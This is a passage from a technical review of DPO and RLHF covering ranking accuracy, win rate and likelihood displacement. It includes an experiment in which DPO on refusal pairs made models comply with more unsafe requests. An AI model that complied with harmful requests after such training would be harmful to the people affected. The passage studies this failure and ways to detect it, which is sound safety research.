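If only the policy network is too limited, RLHF still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO may end up with a worse one, as in the earlier example where it ranked the best of three responses last. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, doesn't necessarily help. If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises the policy for the wrong scores, while DPO doesn't train a separate reward model and can still reach the optimal policy.

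When the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, but neither can represent the true reward, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

The paper argues that in practice the policy network is more likely to fall short, because it has the harder function to learn. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose each token before the rest exists, so it must also learn how the reference model would probably continue. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 for a good ending and 0 otherwise. The reference model reaches a good ending 90% of the time after one opening word and 10% of the time after another. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first opening word over the second by

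$$\frac{0.9e + 0.1}{0.1e + 0.9} \approx 2.2.$$

The reward model only has to recognise a good ending, while the policy also has to represent this factor of 2.2 and a corresponding factor at every other token choice.

The same difference can make DPO need more data. The paper constructs a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this can achieve a squared error proportional to $k \log d / n$. DPO can't do better than $d/n$, because the policy's target depends on many more features. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO's rate is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants.

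That advantage requires a search for the few features that matter, which can take a very large amount of computation. The paper also analyses a method that needs less computation, but its guaranteed error is proportional to $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. For datasets large enough for the limit on DPO to apply, this guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The theorem shows that learning from much less data is possible, but ordinary reward model training uses neither method, so developers may not get this benefit.

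A small experiment found a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs, but the explicit reward models did better than the DPO models on the evaluation, especially with less data.

### Reward models, fresh samples or tuning?

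RLHF differs from ordinary DPO by using a separate reward model and by training its policy on fresh samples of the policy's own text. The fresh samples can't explain the differences in reward accuracy that Lin, Razin and their colleagues measured, because the researchers trained both kinds of reward on the same fixed pairs.

Tuning might explain part of the gaps between explicit and implicit rewards. When Lin and colleagues tried different settings for Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback, accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% for the explicit reward and from 78.1% to 80.5% for the implicit one. The gap was 0.9 points with the best settings for each, but 3.3 points between the best explicit model and the worst implicit one. They also trained the implicit reward for two epochs and the explicit one for one, and the extra epoch may have made the implicit reward transfer less well to other datasets.

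Fresh samples are a more serious alternative explanation when the comparison is between policies. An experiment by Lin and colleagues helps to separate their effect from that of a better reward model. They had a DPO-trained Gemma 2B model generate new responses, used either the explicit or the implicit reward to choose training pairs from them, and trained each version on its pairs with DPO. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the explicit one. Fresh samples alone therefore added about 1 point, and the better reward model added nearly 3 more. The experiment used a single small model, and the table gives no error ranges.

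*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also compares RLHF with online DPO when both use fresh samples. In tests that started from GPT-2 Large, RLHF did better when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and worse when they froze most of the reward model's layers. A separate reward model can therefore change the result even when sampling is equal, but not always for the better.

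Malik and colleagues used a larger model and more careful tuning, and found little difference between PPO and DPO. They trained Tulu 3 8B with PPO, using each of 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The best PPO model scored higher, but most PPO runs with a reasonably accurate reward model only matched DPO, despite having a separate reward model and fresh samples. The PPO scores also come from the best checkpoints across several settings, which favours PPO. PPO did much worse when the reward model started from a different base model than the policy, even if that reward model ranked responses very accurately.

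## Does better ranking make the model's own responses better?

Developers who want a model to rank responses correctly usually also want it to write better ones. But ranking accuracy is measured on responses that existed before training, while the win rate depends on what the model writes now.

### How a good ranker can be a poor writer

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example with one prompt and three possible responses. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 93% of the time. The first two policies in the table are from the paper, and the other two extend the example. The win rate is against the reference model. The DPO loss uses $\beta = 1$ and pairs with one response from the policy and one from the reference model.

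| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 1 of 3 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Policy 1 | 60% | 7% | 33% | 2 of 3 | 0.59 | 69% |
| Policy 2 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 3 of 3 | 0.64 | 71% |
| Policy 3 | 35% | 33% | 32% | 3 of 3 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Policy 4 | 90% | 4% | 6% | 2 of 3 | 0.46 | 83% |

Policy 3 ranks every pair correctly but writes the worst response almost a third of the time. Policy 4 puts B and C in the wrong order, but this hardly affects its win rate because it nearly always writes A. Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two probabilities is larger, while the win rate also depends on how large they are.

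Preference data also cover very few of the responses a model could write. Suppose the data compare only A with B, and training produces a policy that writes A 9% of the time, B 1% and C 90%. This policy has perfect ranking accuracy on the data and a DPO loss of about 0.02, but its win rate is 45%, so it writes worse responses than the reference model.

The win rate can also rise while the ranking stays the same. Zhang and Ranganath analyse fine-tuning on preferred responses alone, when both responses in each pair come from the starting model. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats a random response from that model. If the fine-tuning fits its target perfectly, the new model's win rate over the old one is

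$$0.5 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[w(y)\big],$$

averaged over prompts. In the example, fine-tuning changes the reference model's probabilities to 17%, 50% and 33%. It still ranks only one pair correctly, but its win rate is now 53%. If raters always agreed on a consistent order, and the model had many equally likely responses, the win rate would reach about 67%. So when Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preferred responses barely raised ranking accuracy, the models' writing may still have improved.

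### Two experiments with Pythia

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. To measure win rate, they had the model answer 500 prompts from the training data at checkpoints during one epoch, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising modestly while the win rate fell. The drop in win rate wasn't ordinary overfitting, because the loss was still falling on both training and test data.

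In the other experiment, they changed how much the reference model counts in the loss. With $\ell$ for the policy's log-ratio and $c$ for the reference log-ratio, the loss on a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\ell + \gamma c)\big).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. With $\gamma = 0$, the loss has no reference model and is at or below $\log 2$ exactly when the policy ranks the pair correctly. Chen and colleagues trained models for five epochs at nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 and measured the best model for each value.

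Higher ranking accuracy went with a higher win rate among the models whose weights had moved least from their starting point, and with a lower win rate among those that had moved further. The two measures also moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or higher, a range where Chen and colleagues say the reference model has a stronger influence.

But a stronger influence doesn't necessarily keep the policy close to the reference model. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the better response, the optimal log-ratio is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \gamma c$. The next table gives this optimum in nats for $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 75\%$, with the shift from the reference model in brackets.

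| γ | Reference model wrong by 10 nats | Reference model right by 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 (shift of 21) | 11 (shift of 1) |
| 1 | 1 (shift of 11) | 21 (shift of 11) |
| 2 | −9 (shift of 1) | 31 (shift of 21) |

With $\gamma = 2$, the policy barely moves on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, but it moves a long way on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. Raising $\gamma$ therefore changes which pairs the policy moves on, but does not necessarily reduce the total movement. The measured distances are better evidence than $\gamma$ of how close the policy stays to the reference model.

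Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the reward margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. The experiments are consistent with this but don't measure that ability separately.

Distance between weights is also a crude measure of how much a model has changed, because two changes of the same size can affect the model's text very differently, depending on which weights they involve. KL divergence would measure the change in what the model writes. Within a single training run, distance tends to grow with time, so comparing checkpoints can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of training time.

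The evidence has other limits. A win rate near 50% from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints may be noise. Both experiments use a single small model and one preference dataset.

### Why the two measures should agree at first

A short calculation supports the idea that distance matters. Suppose a small training step from the reference model changes the log-probability of each response $y$ by $\delta(y)$. To first order, the win rate over the reference model changes by the average of $\delta(y)\,w(y)$ over its responses, where $w(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response sampled from the reference model.

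Now suppose the labelled pairs also come from the reference model. If raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$, the expected change in the log-ratio of the preferred response to the dispreferred one is $(2p-1)\big(\delta(y) - \delta(y')\big)$. Averaged over all pairs, this equals $2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2w(y)-1)\,\delta(y)\big]$. Since probabilities must still sum to one, the average of $\delta(y)$ is zero, which leaves $4\,\mathbb{E}[w(y)\,\delta(y)]$. Therefore

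$$\text{change in win rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big].$$

If the average log-ratio rises by 0.1 nats, the win rate rises from 50% to about 52.5%. At this early stage, any step that widens the average gap also improves the model's responses. Ranking accuracy tends to rise too, but it does so only when a pair switches to the correct order.

The formula stops working once the policy writes different text from the reference model, because the labelled pairs no longer represent its responses. This happens early, since an average rise of only 2 nats would imply a win rate of 100%, and DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ can shift a pair by 10 nats or more. HH-RLHF's responses also came from Anthropic's models rather than from Pythia. The calculation suggests why the two measures would rise together at the start, but it can't be used to predict when they will stop doing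 so.

### Is win rate the only measure that matters?

Zhang and Ranganath argue that developers should judge preference learning by win rate. They set two conditions for a measure of a model:

- With one prompt, one response and one opposing response, the score must increase with the probability that raters prefer the model's response.
- If a model mixes two ways of responding, its score must be the correspondingly weighted average of their scores. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

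They prove that only one family of measures meets both conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{opponent}}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy fails the averaging condition, because it doesn't weight responses by how often the model writes them.

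The proof relies heavily on its conditions. Under the averaging condition, a disastrous answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts has almost no effect on the score, so a developer concerned about safety might reasonably reject such a measure. The theorem also leaves the choice of $h$ open, and different choices can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model wins 65% of the time on every prompt, while another wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 25% on the rest. The first has the higher win rate, 65% against 62%, but the second has higher average log-odds of winning.

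Policies 1 and 2 in the first table illustrate another of Zhang and Ranganath's results, that a lower DPO loss can go with a lower win rate. Policy 1 has a lower loss than Policy 2 but also a lower win rate, and its KL divergence from the reference model is slightly higher (0.87 against 0.86). Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate rather than by loss. Policy 2 also has the higher ranking accuracy, so this example is evidence against relying on the loss but not against relying on ranking accuracy.

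Training directly for win rate was difficult. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations whose responses people had ranked. The same automated judge relabelled the training pairs and judged the final responses, so disagreement between annotators and judge couldn't affect the results. RLHF, one way to optimise a form of win rate, still did much worse than its theoretical optimum.

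Perfect ranking in the training signal went with worse responses. The learned reward models agreed with the judge on 81–83% of pairs. When the judge itself supplied the preferences at $\beta = 0.1$, the win rate fell from 69% to 50% on HH-RLHF and from 67% to 54% on OpenAssistant. The versions also differed in that the one with the judge compared each response with a single random response from the reference model, which adds noise, while the RLHF version did not.

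Across all of Zhang and Ranganath's versions of win-rate training, the training loss predicted win rate better than $\beta$ or the source of the preferences did. They conclude that the main obstacle was optimising the objective.

### Does higher ranking accuracy lead to higher win rates?

Deng and colleagues call ranking accuracy "the paramount determinant" of success for DPO-style methods. They tested DPO, SimPO, another variant, α-DPO, and their own method, AMaPO, in the four setups described earlier. For each, they report ranking accuracy on *RM-Bench* and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

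The method with higher ranking accuracy also tends to have the higher win rate, but mostly in comparisons with DPO, which comes last on both measures in every setup. Comparing the methods two at a time within each setup gives 24 comparisons, and the same method is higher on both measures in 19 of them. Twelve of those 19 involve DPO. Among the other three methods, the same method is higher on both measures in only 7 of 12 comparisons, about as often as expected by chance. In the Mistral base setup, for example, α-DPO ranks more pairs correctly than SimPO (58.4% against 56.5%) but has a lower win rate (17.2% against 21.5%).

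Comparisons between setups give less support to the claim that better ranking improves a model's responses. DPO has lower ranking accuracy in the Llama 3 instruct setup than in the base setup (53.4% against 54.6%), but its win rate is more than twice as high (40.3% against 18.2%). This doesn't show that worse ranking improves writing, because the instruct setup starts from a much better chat model, but it does show that ranking accuracy is a poor way to compare models with different starting points.

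Deng and colleagues also varied AMaPO's $\beta$ for Llama 3 8B. Both measures rose and then fell, with the best results around $\beta = 3$. In the Pythia run, by contrast, ranking accuracy kept rising after the win rate started to fall. But AMaPO's loss has no reference model, so its $\beta$ doesn't set a penalty for distance from one. Deng and colleagues cite the Pythia work as showing that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a range of KL divergence, although Chen and colleagues measured the distance between weights.

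### Fresh responses against fixed data

If the two measures diverge because the policy stops writing text like the training pairs, training it on its current responses should help. Tang, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) by applying the same loss, IPO, to two kinds of data. Offline training used a fixed set of labelled pairs, while online training used pairs that the policy wrote as it learned, labelled by a preference model trained on that fixed set. The policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters labelled the fixed set and judged the final responses.

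Tang and colleagues compared policies trained online and offline at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, on two Anthropic datasets (helpfulness and harmlessness), OpenAI's summarisation data and Chatbot Arena. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Better tuning is unlikely to explain this advantage, because they tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

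The offline policies nevertheless classified the fixed pairs more accurately, reaching 60–70% while the online policies stayed below 50%. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. These figures are reward accuracies rather than ranking accuracies, because Tang and colleagues measured each policy's preference relative to the SFT model.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the online policies classify poorly because their training pairs keep changing. As a policy improves, it generates different responses, so its training pairs change too. This training improves its text without teaching it to classify any fixed set of pairs.

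They also tested whether online training simply benefited from more varied or better responses:

- They saved every pair that the online run had produced, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. This helped little on three datasets, but came close to online training on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm, while heavy shuffling made the results much worse.
- They trained offline on pairs written by the strong final policy from the online run. The result was only slightly better than the SFT model.
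- They trained offline on responses similar to those the starting model would write. This did improve the results.

Together, these tests suggest that a comparison helps most when it involves text the policy is currently likely to write. A good response that the policy would almost never produce is less useful for correcting its mistakes.

The size of this benefit for larger models is less certain. Tang and colleagues found that the gap remained when they used larger policies, but none of their models was state of the art even in 2024. Malik and colleagues later found little difference between PPO and DPO on Tulu 3 8B, even though PPO trains on fresh responses.

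### Can distance reconcile these findings?

The sharpest conflict is between the claim that ranking accuracy determines success and the finding that models that rank pairs more accurately can write worse responses. The policy's distance from the reference model partly explains this conflict. When the policy is close to the reference model, the training pairs can still represent what it writes, so improvements on those pairs tend to improve its own responses. When it is further away, training can reduce the loss by changing the probabilities of the training responses without improving what the policy now writes.

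But distance from the reference model can't fully explain win rates, because Tang and colleagues found different win rates at the same KL divergence. The source of the training responses also matters. A policy that has learned to distinguish between old responses can be as far from the reference model as one that has learned to write better responses.

The remaining disagreement may come from the studies' use of different measures. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with distance between weights, Tang and colleagues compared reward accuracy with KL divergence, and Deng and colleagues compared finished models without reporting a distance. A direct test would measure ranking accuracy, reward accuracy, win rate and KL divergence in the same training runs, using both fixed and newly generated responses.

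## What can go wrong when training widens the gap without raising the better response?

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so dividing both by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged. The loss can therefore fall while the preferred response becomes much less likely, as long as the probability of the dispreferred one falls by a larger factor. The table shows three ways for an untrained policy to reach a reward margin of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$.

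| Change in preferred response (nats) | Change in dispreferred response (nats) | Loss | Probability of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | 0.313 | 22,000 times higher |
| 0 | −10 | 0.313 | Unchanged |
| −20 | −30 | 0.313 | 485 million times lower |

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as training lowers the loss.

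The preferred response can become much less likely even as the gap widens. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90 nats on average and that of the dispreferred ones by 26.35, so the gap widened by 14.45. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with those changes would have a loss of 0.21, down from 0.69 at the start of training, even though its preferred response had become about 150,000 times less likely.

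### Where does the probability go?

Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the two annotated responses lose must go to responses outside the pair. The DPO loss has no term for those responses. DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty that covers every possible response, but Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that a penalty covering only the responses in the data leads to the same loss.

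Moving probability to an unlisted response doesn't increase that narrower penalty. If some unlisted response has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the best policy gives each response in the data at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its original probability. Most datasets have only two responses per prompt, so such a response almost certainly exists. The full penalty fits the same loss equally well, so the theorem shows only that the loss can't rule out displacement, not that training will cause it.

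Much of the lost probability seems to go to text the model already favoured. In the Pythia run, unrelated responses lost 27.55 nats of log-probability, even more than the dispreferred ones, while the model's most confident output gained 5.85. Several groups, including Mouiche and Bahi, call this the squeezing effect.

It comes from how a language model turns logits into probabilities. A training step that pushes one token down raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. Suppose the next token has the probabilities below, and one large step pushes down the dispreferred token.

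| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 90% | 95.3% |
| Second | 9% | 4.2% |
| Third | 1% | 0.4% |
| Dispreferred | 0.001% | 0.0002% |

The dispreferred token already had almost no probability, yet the step moved five percentage points from the middle of the distribution to the most likely token. A good response that needs the second token is now half as likely. DPO's upward push on the preferred token cancels this side effect at the point where the two responses diverge, but not at later positions, because the preceding text is then different.

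*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that squeezing intensifies when the dispreferred response is already unlikely, as it usually is late in DPO training. For models that handle images as well as text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the problem to dispreferred responses that the model already rejects easily. DPO reduces the gradient weight on these pairs, but often not enough to prevent the damage.

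The logarithm in the reward also contributes, because the same absolute difference in probability between two responses gives a larger reward margin when both are unlikely. *AlphaPO* (2025) notes that raising a probability from 10% to 15% increases its log by about 0.40, while raising it from 60% to 65% adds 0.08. In a small worked case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), DPO drives both probabilities towards zero.

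### Why similar responses interfere

Displacement can also start within the pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise each response fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

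The gap widens whenever the two gradients differ, because its change is proportional to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$. But the preferred response falls if the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.5$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$, the preferred response falls by 0.5 and the other by 2.5, so the gap widens by 2.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about responses that resemble each other, but describes the preferred response as losing *more* probability than the dispreferred one. This is possible in absolute terms even when the ratio between them grows. If the preferred response drops from 50% to 30% and the dispreferred one from 5% to 1%, the preferred one loses 20 percentage points and the dispreferred one loses 4, but the ratio triples from 10 to 30.

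Razin and colleagues turned this overlap into a score that developers can compute before training. They add up the model's hidden representations across all the tokens of each response, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. This prediction was derived using simplifications, including treating the hidden representations as freely adjustable, so it was also tested experimentally. For each of three models with one to eight billion parameters, UltraFeedback's pairs were ranked by CHES, and DPO was run separately on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. Without exception, the preferred responses' probability fell further as the score increased, and on low-scoring sets it rose. Two simpler measures of similarity,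 including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the falls.

Pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer dispreferred response. Nearly all the representations in current models point in broadly similar directions, so extra tokens in the dispreferred response increase its overlap with the preferred one. CHES therefore partly measures length, so Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version to filter data.

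Overlap explains why the preferred response becomes less likely, but not why its opposite might become more likely. Suppose a model answers with a single word and places its possible answers on one scale, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" can shift its internal state up the scale by one unit, which lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raises that of "Yes" by 1.

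| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 69% |
| No (preferred) | 60% | 28% |
| Never (dispreferred) | 20% | 3% |

"No" has gone from three to about eight times as likely as "Never", so the loss is lower, but the model now usually outputs "Yes". Real models represent words with thousands of numbers, but Razin and colleagues prove the same rule for one-token responses: the tokens that gain most are those whose representations align with the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens.

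They also produced this effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
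|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Mostly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Include "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Include "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | "yes" in other spellings |

The largest fall in the preferred response's probability is the harmless one, because a model that outputs "yes" in lower case still gives the same answer. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

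The experiment also narrows down the cause. Other researchers had blamed limited model capacity, training on many examples or tokens at once, or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues trained on a single example with one token per response, and they also found similar results in models without the supervised stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

Displacement can also happen when training is complete. In the three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, the best response loses probability even at the exact minimum of the loss.

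### A model trained to refuse that refused less often

Two refusals can give the same answer in different words, as "No" and "Never" do. Razin and colleagues tested what happens when developers train on such pairs. They had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, each write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

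| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Training had no competing goal such as helpfulness. Whenever one response refused and the other complied, the data favoured the refusal. The loss went down, but the models complied with more unsafe requests than before training.

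For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a pair shows which refusal is better worded, but not whether to refuse. When DPO lowered the probability of both refusals, some of that probability shifted to harmful answers. Breaking ties by choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results.

Training only on pairs in which both responses were refusals made the model refuse less often. Training only on pairs of two harmful responses did too, but this is weaker evidence for displacement, because those pairs label a harmful response as preferred, which could itself encourage compliance.

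The outcome depended heavily on the data. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Most of those pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. Refusal rates started to drop only when they kept more than 15% of the pairs. DPO also worked as intended on a different set of responses, drawn from a range of models and labelled by people.

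The experiment used two small models from 2024 and a narrow set of prompts, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are universal. They note that developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction-following, where displacement may often be benign. The setting is realistic, though, because developers often train an aligned model further on its own labelled responses. The problem could also grow as the model improves. If a model refuses 90% of the time on every prompt, 81% of its pairs will contain two refusals.

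### When a fall does no harm

Some decline in the preferred response is to be expected. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument from a later paper by Rafailov and colleagues. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big],$$

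which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. If supervised training has made the preferred responses typical of what the reference model writes, they should lose probability on average. *MaPPO* reports the conclusion as saying that the fall is inevitable, which is too strong. The average covers good and bad responses alike, so the preferred ones can rise if the others fall far enough.

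A fall in the better response's probability can also correct the model's overestimate of how often raters prefer it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises the probability of a response when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the model implies. If the model implies an 80% chance and raters prefer the response 60% of the time, the step lowers its probability.

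The best evidence that displacement can be harmless comes from larger models. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a third loss, each at six settings. A reward model compared their answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models. Neither raising the likelihood of preferred responses nor widening the gap between preferred and dispreferred ones reliably improved the answers. With DPO and IPO, models with very wide gaps gave worse answers after about 1,000 training steps.

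A curve fit the relationship between likelihood and answer quality with about 25% less error than a straight line. A curve of this kind always fits at least as well as a line, but this improvement is large. Higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, while slightly lower likelihood gave more varied text and better answers to new prompts.

Shi and colleagues suggest two signs that the decline has gone too far. One is a fall in entropy, or how evenly probability is spread across the ten most likely next tokens. Entropy rises while the preferred tokens are losing their lead over close alternatives, and falls once other tokens begin to dominate. The other sign is a fall in the combined probability of those ten tokens, which means the text is becoming more random.

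These results concern average quality, as judged by a reward model. They don't contradict the refusal experiment, because a model could write better answers to ordinary questions while refusing fewer dangerous ones.

### What do training metrics certify about safety?

Developers who want a model to avoid a certain response often pair it with an acceptable one and watch the training metrics. The table shows how strongly each measurement would support a claim that the model has become safer.

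| Favourable result | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High reward accuracy | The odds have moved towards the allowed responses on most pairs | The disallowed response may still be the more likely one |
| High ranking accuracy | The allowed text is more likely than the disallowed text on most pairs | Both may have lost probability to a worse response |
| Preferred responses gain probability | Training did not displace those texts on average | Harmful answers outside the data may have gained as well |
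| High refusal rate on sampled answers | The model usually refuses those requests | It may comply with other requests |

A falling average loss is even weaker evidence than high reward accuracy that the model ranks responses correctly, because a few pairs can account for much of the fall. But when the loss on a single pair is below the threshold set by the reference model's error, the model is guaranteed to rank that pair correctly.

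High ranking accuracy does not prevent displacement. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the preferred response often remained more likely than the dispreferred one while both became less likely, which is why they distinguish their finding from Chen and colleagues' finding. Wills and colleagues likewise warn that both responses can lose probability even when reward accuracy is high.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to whether the preferred responses became more likely. In the Pythia experiments, IPO and a modified version of DPO each widened the gap by 8.48 nats. Under IPO, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 0.95 nats and that of unrelated responses fell by 7.82. Under the modified DPO, preferred responses gained 1.17 nats and unrelated responses lost 1.42. Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six epochs, longer than is usual for DPO, so shorter runs may show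 smaller changes.

A model can also rank a refusal above every individual harmful answer to a dangerous request and still be more likely to answer harmfully than to refuse, because there are countless harmful answers and their probabilities add up. It can also rank a harmful answer above a particular refusal and still be more likely to refuse, so a wrongly ranked pair doesn't show that the model is unsafe. Sampling answers and counting refusals measures the behaviour directly.

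The pairs that the starting model gets most wrong need the largest shifts, and DPO rarely corrected wrong rankings in the runs by Chen and colleagues. If a model strongly favours a harmful answer before preference training, DPO might therefore reduce the loss on that pair and still leave the harmful answer ahead. This is an inference, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the most dangerous mistakes are also the largest errors in nats.

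### When models label data for their successors

When a model labels new preference pairs, a model trained on those labels can learn its mistakes. This matters more when the mistakes follow a pattern. Random errors largely cancel out across similar pairs, so the trained model can become more accurate than the labeller. But if the labeller always picks the more confident-sounding answer, it mislabels every pair in which that answer is worse, and more data reinforces the error.

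The *RM-Bench* results suggest that ranking responses by a DPO policy's own probabilities produces systematic errors of this kind. The DPO policies ranked most pairs wrongly when the worse answer had the better style. If one of them labelled such pairs by probability, more than 80% of the labels would be wrong. A model trained on those labels that learned them perfectly would have 100% reward accuracy on its training data, and its training metrics would not reveal the errors.

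Developers don't need to label data this way, because they can use a separate reward model or a judge that writes verdicts. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the choice of labeller did affect the next model. Its win rate rose more when an explicit reward model chose the training pairs than when DPO's implicit reward did. But both versions improved, so the experiment is evidence that a weaker labeller slows progress, but not that errors accumulate from one generation to the next.

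### Would other safeguards catch these failures?

Developers who use DPO usually also use supervised training, reinforcement learning on fresh samples and separate safety tests, each of which could limit the damage.

Supervised training seems to help mainly when it happens during preference training. Shi and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron added a loss term that keeps preferred responses likely. Such a term also prevented the drop in refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. When Mouiche and Bahi instead gave Pythia an extended supervised stage before DPO, the log-probability of preferred responses still fell by 12.20 nats, slightly more than without the extended stage.

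Reinforcement learning on fresh samples addresses the cause more directly. If probability moves to a harmful answer, the model will start to write that answer, and a reward model can then give it a low score. This works only if the reward model detects the harm and new samples are drawn as the model changes. The refusal experiment also used responses that the models had written themselves, but it collected them once, before training, so nothing in the data penalised the harmful answers that became more likely later.

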